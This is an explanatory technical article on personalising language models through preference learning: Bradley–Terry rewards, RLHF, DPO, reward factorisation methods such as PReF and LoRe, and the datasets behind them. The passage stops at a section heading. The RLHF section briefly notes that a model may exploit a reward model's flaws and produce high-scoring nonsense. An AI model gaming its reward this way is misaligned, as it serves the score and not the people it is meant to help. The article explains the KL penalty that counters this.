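# Personalising language models with factorised rewards and value-augmented sampling

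## Reward models and disagreement between users

Personalising a language model means adapting its answers to the tastes of a person or group. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from training it to give answers that score well under a reward model, a second network that assigns a score r(x, y) to an answer y given a prompt x. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. Reward factorisation replaces this with a personal score, a weighted sum of scoring functions that all users share. Value-augmented sampling (VAS) steers a frozen language model towards a chosen reward, one small piece of text at a time. Context-conditioned preference optimisation instead trains the language model itself to read a user's preferences from its prompt. All three build on the same methods for learning scores from people's choices and using those scores to shape answers.

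### From choices to scores, and from scores to answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, put typical vocabularies at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

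π₀(y | x) = π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x, y₁) · π₀(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here π₀ stands for the base model, the frozen language model whose output someone wants to personalise.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that people often cannot say why they prefer one answer to another. Choosing is easier than explaining, so most training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers, and a record of which one the person picked.

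The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to rewards. It assumes that the probability of preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0.

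To train the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the observed choices become as probable as possible. For a pair in which the person chose y, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below. Reward models are usually evaluated by held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs for which the model ranks the user's preferred answer higher.

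Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling answers and scoring them. The last step needs a brake. A reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that a language model may exploit its flaws and end up producing nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

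E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

with both averages over answers from π, the model in training. The KL divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The number τ sets the price of moving. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced, carried a penalty of this kind at every token.

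This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

The best model under the penalty is the base model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose the base model gives only two answers, equally often, and one has a reward 1 point higher. The new model gives that answer 73% of the time with τ = 1 and 98% of the time with τ = 0.25. Z(x), the term that makes the probabilities add up to one, requires a sum over every possible answer. That sum can't be computed for real text, so practical methods have to approximate the solution or avoid the sum.

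Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets round it with some algebra. Solving the equation above for the reward gives r(x, y) = τ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + τ · log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

−log σ(τ · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − τ · log[π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)])

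*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents a method for training a language model directly on preference data, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. This makes personalisation harder because the preferences are stored in the language model's parameters. Adapting the model to someone with different preferences takes another round of training, unless the model is also given information about the user.

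Best-of-N leaves the parameters alone. The base model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the winner:

y = the answer with the highest r(x, y) among y₁, …, y_N

Switching to another user's reward requires only rescoring the answers, but every reply requires generating N of them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied how far choosing the best answer moves the output from the base model. They showed that log N − (N − 1)/N, which the literature had treated as the exact KL divergence from the base model, is only an upper bound, and that the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats an ordinary one, cannot exceed N/(N + 1). With 4 answers, the divergence is at most 0.64 and the win rate at most 80%; with 16, the limits are 1.84 and 94%. The reward determines which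 answer wins, so these figures don't measure whether a person would agree with its choice.

### Why one reward for everyone fails

The Bradley–Terry loss does not account for who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell the two groups apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time. Or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. The second policy satisfies slightly fewer people on average (0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02%, against 51%), though it seems fairer.

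When users split 51/49 between two answers, RLHF can do little more than reproduce the split or favour the majority. A reward model that fits the split perfectly gives the first answer a lead of just 0.04, the same lead it would assign if every person were close to indifferent. If the base model gives both answers equally often, optimising that reward with τ = 1 yields the first answer 51% of the time. Lowering τ pushes the model towards always giving the majority's answer. No value of τ recovers the fact that the choices came from two groups with firm and opposite tastes.

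Barreto and colleagues put the general case as a game. A player picks y or y′, and a randomly drawn user then accepts or rejects the pick. Let z be the probability that this user prefers y. A player who must choose before seeing the user can do no better than max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over users. A player who sees the user first earns E[max(z, 1 − z)], and

E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

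Suppose three users prefer y to y′ with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, so the uninformed player always picks y and succeeds 60% of the time. The informed player picks y for the first two users and y′ for the third, and succeeds with probability (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, or about 87%. If the third user's probability were 0.7 instead, both players would pick y for everyone and succeed 80% of the time. Knowing the user therefore helps only when users prefer different answers, not when they prefer the same answer with different strengths. Barreto and colleagues add that where everyone agrees, a model that distinguishes between users may need more training data to do as well as one that doesn't.

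Training a language model with a single reward for all users implicitly assumes that they share the same preferences. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) calls this assumption "preference uniformity" and accepts that it may be reasonable for matters such as factuality and safety. On other matters, the single reward acts as a majority vote, and where the majority and minority conflict, the minority can receive answers that are entirely wrong for them.

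Poddar and colleagues tested the failure directly with UltraFeedback-P, a dataset they built from UltraFeedback. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes UltraFeedback as a collection of answers that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. UltraFeedback-P uses simulated users, which are formulas or language models that supply the labels in place of people. Each one always picks the answer with the higher score on a single attribute. UF-P-2 has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, and keeps only the pairs of answers on which the two disagree. UF-P-4 has one user for each of the four attributes and drops the pairs on which all four agree.

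On UF-P-2, a single Bradley–Terry reward model built on GPT-2 reached a held-out accuracy of 49.8%, and one built on Llama 2 reached 47.2%. Accuracy near chance is expected here because the two users disagree about every pair, so any shared ranking is right for one and wrong for the other. The result on UF-P-4 is more informative because some users agree on some pairs, yet the GPT-2 model still reached only 53.5%. When Poddar and colleagues kept only the honesty user's choices, a Bradley–Terry model reached 77.0%, so the preferences were learnable, and mixing them made the reward model less accurate.

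Real people seldom fall into neat groups. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and chose among four answers. Two leaned towards opposite values, one balanced them, and one was a language model's default reply. The analysis used two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. People's average positions bunched around the middle, yet in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched 41% of the human scores. Because the survey's answers were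 written to differ in values, it shows that people disagree when offered such a choice, but not how often one arises in ordinary chat.

### Where to keep what is known about a user

Personalisation methods can store information about a user in a few weights, in the prompt or in the model's own parameters. In PReF, the method Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) present in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and in LoRe, each user u has a short list of weights, λ_u, that set how much each shared reward function counts. A prompt can include a description of the user, a group name or a record of earlier choices, which the model reads before it answers or scores. Storing the information in the model's parameters means keeping a separate copy of the network, or a small add-on to it, for every user. A separate reward model per user is impractical, since in a test by Shenfeld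 and colleagues such a model needed over 500 comparisons from one person to reach its full performance.

These approaches overlap. Poddar and colleagues' method uses an encoder, a network that compresses a few of a user's choices into a list of numbers, and the reward model takes this list as input along with the answer. The list is compact, like a set of weights, but the encoder infers it from examples, much as a model would infer preferences from a prompt.

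### The data behind the comparisons

Methods that learn individual tastes need data that record who chose what, and few datasets do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked with language models about subjects they chose, and were encouraged to raise values and controversies. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale recorded as 1 to 100. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews white, Western and educated.

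Because participants wrote their own prompts, no two of them judged the same pair of answers. Bose and colleagues also had little data per person, with fewer than four training examples for the average user even after they dropped the least active participants.

Community Alignment, another dataset labelled by people, addresses both gaps. Zhang and colleagues collected a median of 67 comparisons per annotator, against 19 in PRISM, and had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts. They also changed how the candidate answers were generated. When a model writes four answers independently, the set contains one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses this technique for three of the four opening answers in each conversation, and the fourth is a default reply.

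Training PReF requires several users' preferences between the same two answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues made their own dataset, Attributes. It defines seven qualities with two opposite traits each, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. Each simulated user prefers two traits from different qualities, which gives 84 combinations. A model told to display contrasting traits wrote two answers to each of 100 prompts, and GPT-4o, told to prefer the user's traits, chose between them. The simulated users therefore disagree by design, and the traits behind their disagreements are known in advance.

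Shenfeld and colleagues' version of PRISM keeps the real participants' profiles but discards their ratings. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o read 50 profiles and predicted which answer each person would prefer. Shenfeld and colleagues' results on PRISM are therefore based on a language model's guesses about people's preferences, while Bose and colleagues' are based on people's own choices.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) simulates users by combining reward models' scores instead of by role-playing. Zollo and colleagues gathered eight good answers to each prompt from leading models of the time and scored them all with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a random set of ten weights, and that user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its ten scores. One setting controls how much the users vary, from users who each nearly copy a single reward model to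 users who are all much alike. These users disagree more than role-played ones do. The most popular answer won a majority for only about half the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when Zollo and colleagues had a reward model score answers on behalf of 500 written personas. But Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble people, and each user's reward is a weighted sum by construction, which is exactly the form that reward factorisation assumes.

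| Dataset | Who supplies the labels | Users | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | People | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations |
| Community Alignment | People | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons |
| Attributes | GPT-4o playing a user with two traits | 84 | 100 pairs per user |
| PReF's version of PRISM | GPT-4o playing a PRISM participant | 1,500 | About 110,000 comparisons |
| UltraFeedback-P | A rule applied to GPT-4's scores | 2 or 4 | About 4,000 or 7,500 pairs per user |
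| PersonalLLM | Weighted sums of ten reward models | As many as needed | 10,402 prompts with 8 answers each |

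## Reward factorisation: a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared ones

With J shared reward functions, user u's reward for answer y to prompt x is the weighted sum

r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y) = λ_u1 φ₁(x, y) + λ_u2 φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_uJ φ_J(x, y)

The base reward functions φ₁ to φ_J score the answer on J scales. The user weights λ_u set how much each scale counts, and a negative weight means the user dislikes what the scale measures. Three groups proposed this model at about the same time. Shenfeld and colleagues call it PReF, Bose and colleagues call it LoRe, and Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call it the reward-feature model. The groups differ in how they train the base functions and which weights they allow.

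Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(u prefers y to y′ | x) = σ(λ_u · Δφ), where Δφ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)

Suppose φ₁ scores detail and φ₂ scores formality, and y is one point more detailed than y′ but half a point less formal, so Δφ = (1, −0.5). Ana likes both, but detail more, so her weights are (1.5, 0.5). Her reward difference is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, so she prefers y with probability 0.78. Ben dislikes detail and likes formality, with weights (−1, 1). His reward difference is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so he prefers y with probability 0.18. Averaging their weights gives (0.25, 0.75), a reward difference of −0.125 and a probability of 0.47. A shared reward built this way predicts almost no preference for either person, although both have clear preferences.

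Doubling Ana's weights would raise her probability of choosing the answer she ranks higher from 0.78 to 0.92, without changing which answer that is. The direction of λ_u determines the ranking, and its length affects only how consistently the user's choices follow it.

The model is linear only in the weights. The base functions φ come from a neural network that reads the whole prompt and answer, so they can be as complicated as the network allows. Barreto and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the user's part simple. When φ is fixed, fitting a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression. Developers can also add hand-written scores, such as for safety or factuality, to the learned functions. Finally, methods already exist for steering a language model towards any weighted sum of rewards, given the weights.

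### Users and answer pairs as a matrix

Imagine a table with a row for every user and a column for every pair of answers. Each cell holds the log-odds that the user prefers the first answer, log(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the logistic function. Under the factorised model the whole table is a product of two smaller ones:

log-odds = ΛᵀΦ

Λ has a column of J weights for each user, and Φ has a column of J differences Δφ for each pair. Multiplying ΛᵀΦ gives a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Its rank is at most J, so every user's row is a weighted sum of the same J rows. Real preferences can fit this form only approximately, but it greatly reduces the number of values to estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues' version of PRISM has 1,500 users and 2,262 pairs, so the full table has about 3.4 million cells. With J = 6, Λ and Φ together contain 22,572 numbers, and there are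 roughly 110,000 labels available, or nearly five per number.

Recommender systems have long relied on the same assumption. Bose and colleagues trace LoRe to collaborative ranking, in which each person compares only a few items and the system predicts the rest of their ranking from the choices of people with similar tastes. A shop's catalogue is finite, so the system can store J learned numbers for every product. For a language model, an item is a prompt together with an answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and texts of 2,048 tokens, the number of possible items has more than 9,000 digits. Reward factorisation therefore replaces the stored table with a network that computes φ from the text.

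### How PReF learns the base functions

PReF starts from overlapping labels, where many users judge the same pair of answers. GPT-4o labelled every pair in both orders, and Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the two verdicts to cancel any bias towards one position. The averages form a matrix A of users and pairs, with 1 where a user chose the first answer, 0 where the user chose the second, and ½ where the two verdicts conflicted. The labels fill the whole matrix in Attributes and about 3% of it in the PRISM version.

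The next step applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to A. SVD breaks a matrix into a sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. Every pattern multiplies a list with one number per user by a list with one number per pair. Keeping the J largest patterns gives

A ≈ B S Cᵀ

where B has a row for each user, C has a row for each pair, and S is a diagonal matrix of the patterns' sizes. PReF shares the sizes equally between the two sides, setting Λᵀ = B S^½ and Φ = S^½ Cᵀ.

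Suppose Ana and Cara choose the first answer in pairs 1 and 2 and the second answer in pairs 3 and 4, while Ben does the opposite. SVD can reproduce all twelve entries of A with two patterns, one linking Ana and Cara to pairs 1 and 2 and the other linking Ben to pairs 3 and 4. But the log-odds behind these choices need only one scale, with positive weights for Ana and Cara and a negative weight for Ben. Because SVD works on the recorded choices rather than the log-odds, its result is only a sensible starting point.

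SVD also yields numbers only for the pairs in the table. To score new text, PReF trains a network to produce J numbers for any prompt and answer. The default network is the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with a linear output layer. At this stage, training uses a squared-error loss to make the difference between the network's outputs for two answers match that pair's column of Φ.

Finally, PReF returns to the choices themselves. It adjusts the network and every training user's weights together to minimise

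−Σ log σ(λ_u · Δφ) + κ Σ ‖λ_u‖²

Here Δφ is the chosen answer's scores minus the rejected answer's. The first sum runs over all choices, and the second runs over users and penalises large weights. Shenfeld and colleagues set κ to 0.02. They used J = 8 with 500 training steps for Attributes and J = 6 with 1,000 steps for PRISM.

### Why the starting point matters

The choice loss is convex in the weights when the base scores are fixed, so training the weights alone can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. It is also convex in the scores when the weights are fixed, but it isn't convex in both together, because the model multiplies them. For example, with one user, one pair and J = 1, a weight of 2 and a score difference of 1 give a product of 2 and a loss of 0.13, and so do a weight of −2 and a difference of −1. Halfway between these solutions, the weight and the difference are both zero and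 the loss is 0.69, whereas a convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at the midpoint is also zero, so training that began there would stay there, with a weight that carries no information about the user.

Shenfeld and colleagues say the problem of fitting user weights and scoring heads together has many local minima, including some with uninformative user weights. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which applies the factorised reward to image generation, approaches the joint problem by fitting each user's weights with the scoring heads fixed, then updating the heads with the weights fixed, and repeating. This makes the weights easy to fit at each step, but the joint problem is still not convex.

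Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF's SVD initialisation and its penalty on the weights by training ten models from different random seeds for each version of the method. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the model scores a random case in which the user chose the first answer higher than a random case in which the user chose the second. Chance is 0.5. Replacing the SVD initialisation with random numbers made the results vary much more between seeds, especially for new users. Removing the penalty also made them vary more. Both steps therefore make training more reliable, which matters to a developer who will train the base functions once and reuse them for everyone.

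A later test suggests they don't make it dependable enough. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, retrained PReF on the most diverse setting of PersonalLLM, with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the base model. Its held-out pairwise accuracy was 94.4% for users from the training data but only 81.1% for new users. A single Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't personalise, reached 90.3% for the training users and 90.5% for new ones, so PReF improved accuracy only for users it had trained on and reduced it for new users. Lee and colleagues also left PReF out of two tests on PRISM because its performance was unstable.

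The weighted sum is unlikely to be at fault, because Lee and colleagues' own method uses the same form of reward and scored 95.6% for training users and 95.1% for new ones. In their method, an encoder infers the weights from a user's choices, with help from patterns learned across the population. PReF's problem may come from base functions fitted too closely to the training users, or from the separate step that fits weights for a new user, but the experiment doesn't show which.

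### Why a single base function has no fixed meaning

It is tempting to read φ₁ as "detail" and λ_u1 as "how much this user likes detail". In the example with Ana and Ben those names were stipulated. Learned base functions have no such names, and the training data cannot supply them. For any invertible J × J matrix R,

ΛᵀΦ = (ΛᵀR⁻¹)(RΦ)

Mixing the base functions with R and unmixing the weights with R⁻¹ leaves every user's reward exactly as it was.

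In the example of Ana and Ben, we can replace detail and formality with their sum and their difference. For the same pair of answers, Δφ changes from (1, −0.5) to (0.5, 1.5). Ana's weights become (1, 0.5) and Ben's become (0, −1). Ana's reward difference is still 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, and Ben's is still −1.5. But Ben's weight on the first base function is now zero, where it used to be −1. Both descriptions predict the same probability for every pair, so no number of choices could show which one is right.

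In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) consider what this means for interpreting base functions that are directions in a reward model's internal representation. A suitable R can align a single base function as closely as desired with a named concept, such as fluency, without changing any prediction. The data can determine only each user's complete reward and the space of rewards that the base functions span together. To get readable axes, Eldagla and colleagues take the principal directions along which users' complete rewards differ, then apply varimax, a rotation that makes each axis depend strongly on a few components and weakly on the rest.

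They also split the weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal remainder:

λ_u = λ̄ + δ_u

Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward model for the population, so comparing results with and without δ_u measures how much the personal part adds. *Personalize at Test Time* uses the same split, with a penalty that pulls the personal part towards zero when a user has given only a few choices. Eldagla and colleagues penalise the size of the resulting rewards instead of the weights, so their penalty doesn't depend on R.

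PReF's penalty, by contrast, depends on R, but it doesn't determine what each base function means. Rotating the weights leaves their length unchanged, so every rotated set of base functions is equally good. The penalty also doesn't fix the overall scale by itself, because doubling φ and halving all the weights leaves the predictions unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. The SVD start and the limited number of training steps must therefore help stabilise the result.

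Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name what PReF had learned. They scored the answers in the Attributes dataset with the trained base functions and computed the principal components of those scores, the directions along which the scores vary most. For each component, they gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and asked what separated them. A further prompt shortened the reply to a phrase of the form "X vs. Y". The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match traits used to build the dataset.

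Using principal components instead of φ₁, φ₂ and so on avoids the problem of rotations. Stretching one base function and shrinking its weights would still change the components, so the labels partly reflect the scale that training happened to settle on. The match with known traits is good evidence that PReF can recover built-in structure, but Shenfeld and colleagues recovered only some of the traits, and these belonged to simulated users who had been told what to like.

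### How many base functions, and how much data

More base functions can represent finer differences between people, but they also require more answers from each person to fit the weights. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found that AUC rose with J and that the gains became small beyond six. The singular values of the training labels, plotted in order of size, fall steeply and then flatten at about the same number. Since SVD takes little time compared with training a network, a developer could use this bend to choose J without training a model for every candidate value.

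The figure of six describes the variety in GPT-4o's guesses about PRISM participants when limited to 40 answers, not the number of ways in which people differ. The number needed depends on the data. Bose and colleagues chose J by validation from a range of 2 to 50. Barreto and colleagues, whose simulated users judged answers on 13 criteria, needed 32 learned base functions before greater disagreement among users stopped reducing accuracy. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses PReF with 16 base functions and LoRe with 8 as baselines for a new ranking model.

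Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and the size of the network on PRISM. AUC rose with more data and generally with larger networks. The gap in AUC between small and large networks narrowed as the data grew, which suggests that a small network can be enough for the base functions when labels are plentiful.

### LoRe: the same sum with restricted weights

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the base functions and cannot reverse any of them. This limits the preferences that a given number of base functions can express, but it also removes much of the freedom in R, because most choices of R would produce negative weights or weights with the wrong total. R can still renumber the base functions.

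Bose and colleagues describe three ways to build φ from an existing reward model. The simplest freezes the model, takes the list of numbers e(x, y) that it computes just before its final score, and learns a single matrix M:

φ(x, y) = M e(x, y)

A small neural network can replace M and capture more complicated scores. A developer with more data can also adjust the earlier layers with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a large model. Bose and colleagues used the single matrix M in all their experiments, with 4,096 numbers in e(x, y).

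Training fits M and all the users' weights together, without an SVD start or a squared-error stage. The loss averages over each user's own choices before adding users up, so a person with 10 comparisons counts as much as one with 100. Similar texts have similar values of e(x, y), so a choice about one pair also affects the scores of similar texts, and LoRe doesn't need several people to judge the same pair. It can therefore train on PRISM's original ratings. PReF's SVD step wouldn't work on those ratings, because each column would have only one label and no two users' rows would have an entry in common.

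The single matrix also keeps LoRe small. For the 643 training users in Bose and colleagues' PRISM experiment, ten base functions would need 10 × 4,096 + 10 × 643 = 47,390 trainable numbers. Bose and colleagues count about 2.4 million for Poddar and colleagues' encoder method. Each extra training user adds J numbers to LoRe's total and none to the encoder's, but with ten base functions LoRe would stay smaller up to about 230,000 users. Its small size doesn't protect it against overfitting, however. Eldagla and colleagues also describe a preprocessing fault that affected the accuracies Bose and colleagues published.

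Bose and colleagues also show how to factorise language models directly. DPO expresses a reward through the probabilities of the model that it trains, so each base function can become

φ_j(x, y) = τ · log(π_j(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

for a language model π_j. Training then adjusts J language models and the users' weights together on preference pairs, and a new user again needs only weights. The derivation removes the separate reward model at the price of training J language models, and Bose and colleagues report no experiment with it.

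### The reward-feature model and its rivals

Barreto and colleagues built their model from Gemma 1.1, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and replaced its final layer with J outputs. Training changes the whole network, unlike in the single-matrix form of LoRe. Each user's weights can be positive or negative and can add up to any total.

| Method | Network behind φ | User weights | How training starts |
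|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters by default | Any sign, with a penalty on size | SVD of the users' labels |
| LoRe | One new layer on a frozen reward model | Non-negative, summing to one | Joint training from the outset |
| Reward-feature model | Gemma 1.1, 2 billion parameters | Any sign | Joint training from Gemma's existing parameters |

Their mathematical analysis asks how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose m people each label n pairs. With a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they bound the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its true average loss over the population. When m is large, the main term of the bound is

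√(2g · (W/n + D) / m)

W is the average variance of the loss within one person's choices, D is the variance of the average loss between people, and g depends only on how certain the bound should be. Collecting more labels per person reduces W/n but not D, so some error remains even with unlimited labels from a fixed group. If W and D are equal, taking 10 labels from each of 600 people instead of 100 from each of 60 cuts the term to about a third.

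For a fixed labelling budget, the bound is lowest with one label per person. However, one label is hardly enough to fit a person's weights, and the bound limits only the gap between training loss and true loss, not how low the loss can go. The result still supports recruiting more people over collecting more labels from each.

For their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues computed 13 simple properties of each answer in UltraFeedback, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different users. The reward-feature model was trained only on the choices of a group of training users, 60 by default, without access to the properties. Each time an example came up, a randomly drawn training user labelled it. Barreto and colleagues then tested the model on 500 new users, fitting each user's weights while keeping the base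 functions frozen.

| Model | Choices from each new user | Held-out pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 10 | 62.6% |
| Personal final layer on that reward model | 10 | 62.9% |
| Small shared network retrained with new users' weights, 3 layers | 10 | 55.4% |
| The same with 3 layers | 100 | 57.1% |
| Reward-feature model, J = 32 | 10 | 70.5% |

The most informative comparison is with the personal final layer. It also computes a weighted sum for each user, but Barreto and colleagues trained the underlying scores without using information about who had made each choice. It did barely better than the single reward. When training ignores who chose what, opposite choices cancel out, so the network is unlikely to keep the properties on which people disagree. Adding personal weights afterwards can't easily recover those properties, at least not from ten choices.

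The retrained shared network follows a design by Park and colleagues, which keeps the large model frozen and learns a small network together with the new users' weights. It did worse than the single reward with ten choices from each user. Barreto and colleagues at first suspected that it had too many parameters for so few examples, but with 100 choices from each user it improved only slightly and still did worse than the single reward.

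Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of a user's choices to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o in the prompt and asked which of two new answers the user would prefer. Both performed at about chance. The task may have put the models at a disadvantage, since a liking for adverbs is unlike the qualities they are trained to favour. The researchers therefore tried a user who preferred the more helpful answer by UltraFeedback's scores. Gemini reached 63.4% without any examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o reached 63.9% with ten. Both models predicted this preference better than chance, but the examples made no visible difference. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can infer from a prompt.

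On Poddar and colleagues' UF-P-4 dataset, the reward-feature model averaged 61.6% accuracy, about the same as the 61.5% they had reported for their encoder. The two tests used different procedures for choosing examples, and both measured accuracy only for users from the training data.

Simulated users whose preferences are the sum of 13 likes and dislikes suit a model that adds up weighted scores, so Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one and adapted to the one left out, using 50 of its choices. Because reward models agree on most answers, they kept only the pairs on which at least three differed from the majority. The reward-feature model matched or beat both the single reward and the personal final layer in most cases. However, each reward model reflects the average taste of many people,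 and the filter selects the pairs on which personalisation can help most.

### Base functions without user identities

Some methods don't need to know who made each choice. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 preference pairs with no user labels. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's internal representation from the chosen answer's. Principal component analysis of these differences gives 2,048 or 4,096 perpendicular directions, depending on the model, and each direction serves as a base function.

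This avoids the cancelling that made Barreto and colleagues' personal final layer fail. If one person chooses y and another chooses y′, their differences are z and −z, which pull a shared reward in opposite directions. The covariance matrix that the analysis uses depends on z zᵀ, which is the same for both. The drawback is that reversing any choice leaves the matrix unchanged, apart from the effect of centring the data, so the method finds the directions along which paired answers differ most, whether or not people care about them. The directions also have no natural sign, and expressing a preference may require both a direction and its opposite.

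Luo and colleagues tested the method on five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, and treated each as a user preference to learn from five examples. They gave more weight to directions that predicted those examples well. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, accuracy rose from 71.4% for a single trained score to 90.0% for a weighted sum of 100 directions chosen by principal component analysis. Random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the improvement came from having many scores to choose between, and about five points came from using principal components. With a stronger 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, the single score reached 84.4%, the better of two random sets 87.5%, and the principal components 93.1%.

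Gains levelled off at around 100 directions, far more than the six or eight that PReF uses. With only three examples, fewer directions sometimes worked better, because three examples were too few to weight so many directions correctly. Learning φ from labelled users can capture the differences between people in a few scores, leaving fewer weights to estimate from each new user's answers.

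## Learning a new user's weights from a few answers

After training, the base reward functions stay frozen and a new user needs only J numbers. Each choice the user makes supplies a vector Δφᵢ, the chosen answer's scores minus the rejected answer's. The user's weights are the λ that minimises

L(λ) = −Σ log σ(λ · Δφᵢ) + (ρ/2) ‖λ‖²

This is PReF's training loss for a single user with φ held fixed, known in statistics as regularised logistic regression. The factor of one half simplifies the formulas below and makes ρ twice the κ of the training loss. Shenfeld and colleagues' printed formula adds the penalty to a log-likelihood, but maximising that sum would favour ever larger weights. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020), a paper on learning from yes-or-no feedback, adds the penalty to the loss and notes that the result has exactly one minimum.

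That minimum is unique because the loss curves upwards in every direction. Each choice adds a curvature of p(1 − p)(Δφ)², which is never negative, and the penalty adds ρ everywhere. A standard solver therefore reaches the same weights from any starting point.

Suppose a user has answered one question, with Δφ = (1, 0). Without a penalty, the loss keeps falling as λ₁ grows, so no finite weight is best, and λ₂ could be anything. With ρ = 0.1, the solution is (1.63, 0), which gives the user an 84% probability of making the same choice again. The second weight is zero because the answer doesn't depend on it, so only the penalty determines its value.

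Before a new user answers anything, all their weights are zero, so every response gets the same reward. PReF therefore treats the user as indifferent, even to qualities that nearly all its training users liked. After only a few answers, this default still strongly influences the estimated weights.

Users can also give more information per question by choosing from several answers. *FaST* (2025) fits only a user's weights over frozen scoring functions, as PReF does, but sets the probability of choosing y from K candidates to

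exp(λ · φ(x, y)) / Σ exp(λ · φ(x, y_k))

where the sum runs over all the candidates. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

### Choosing the next question

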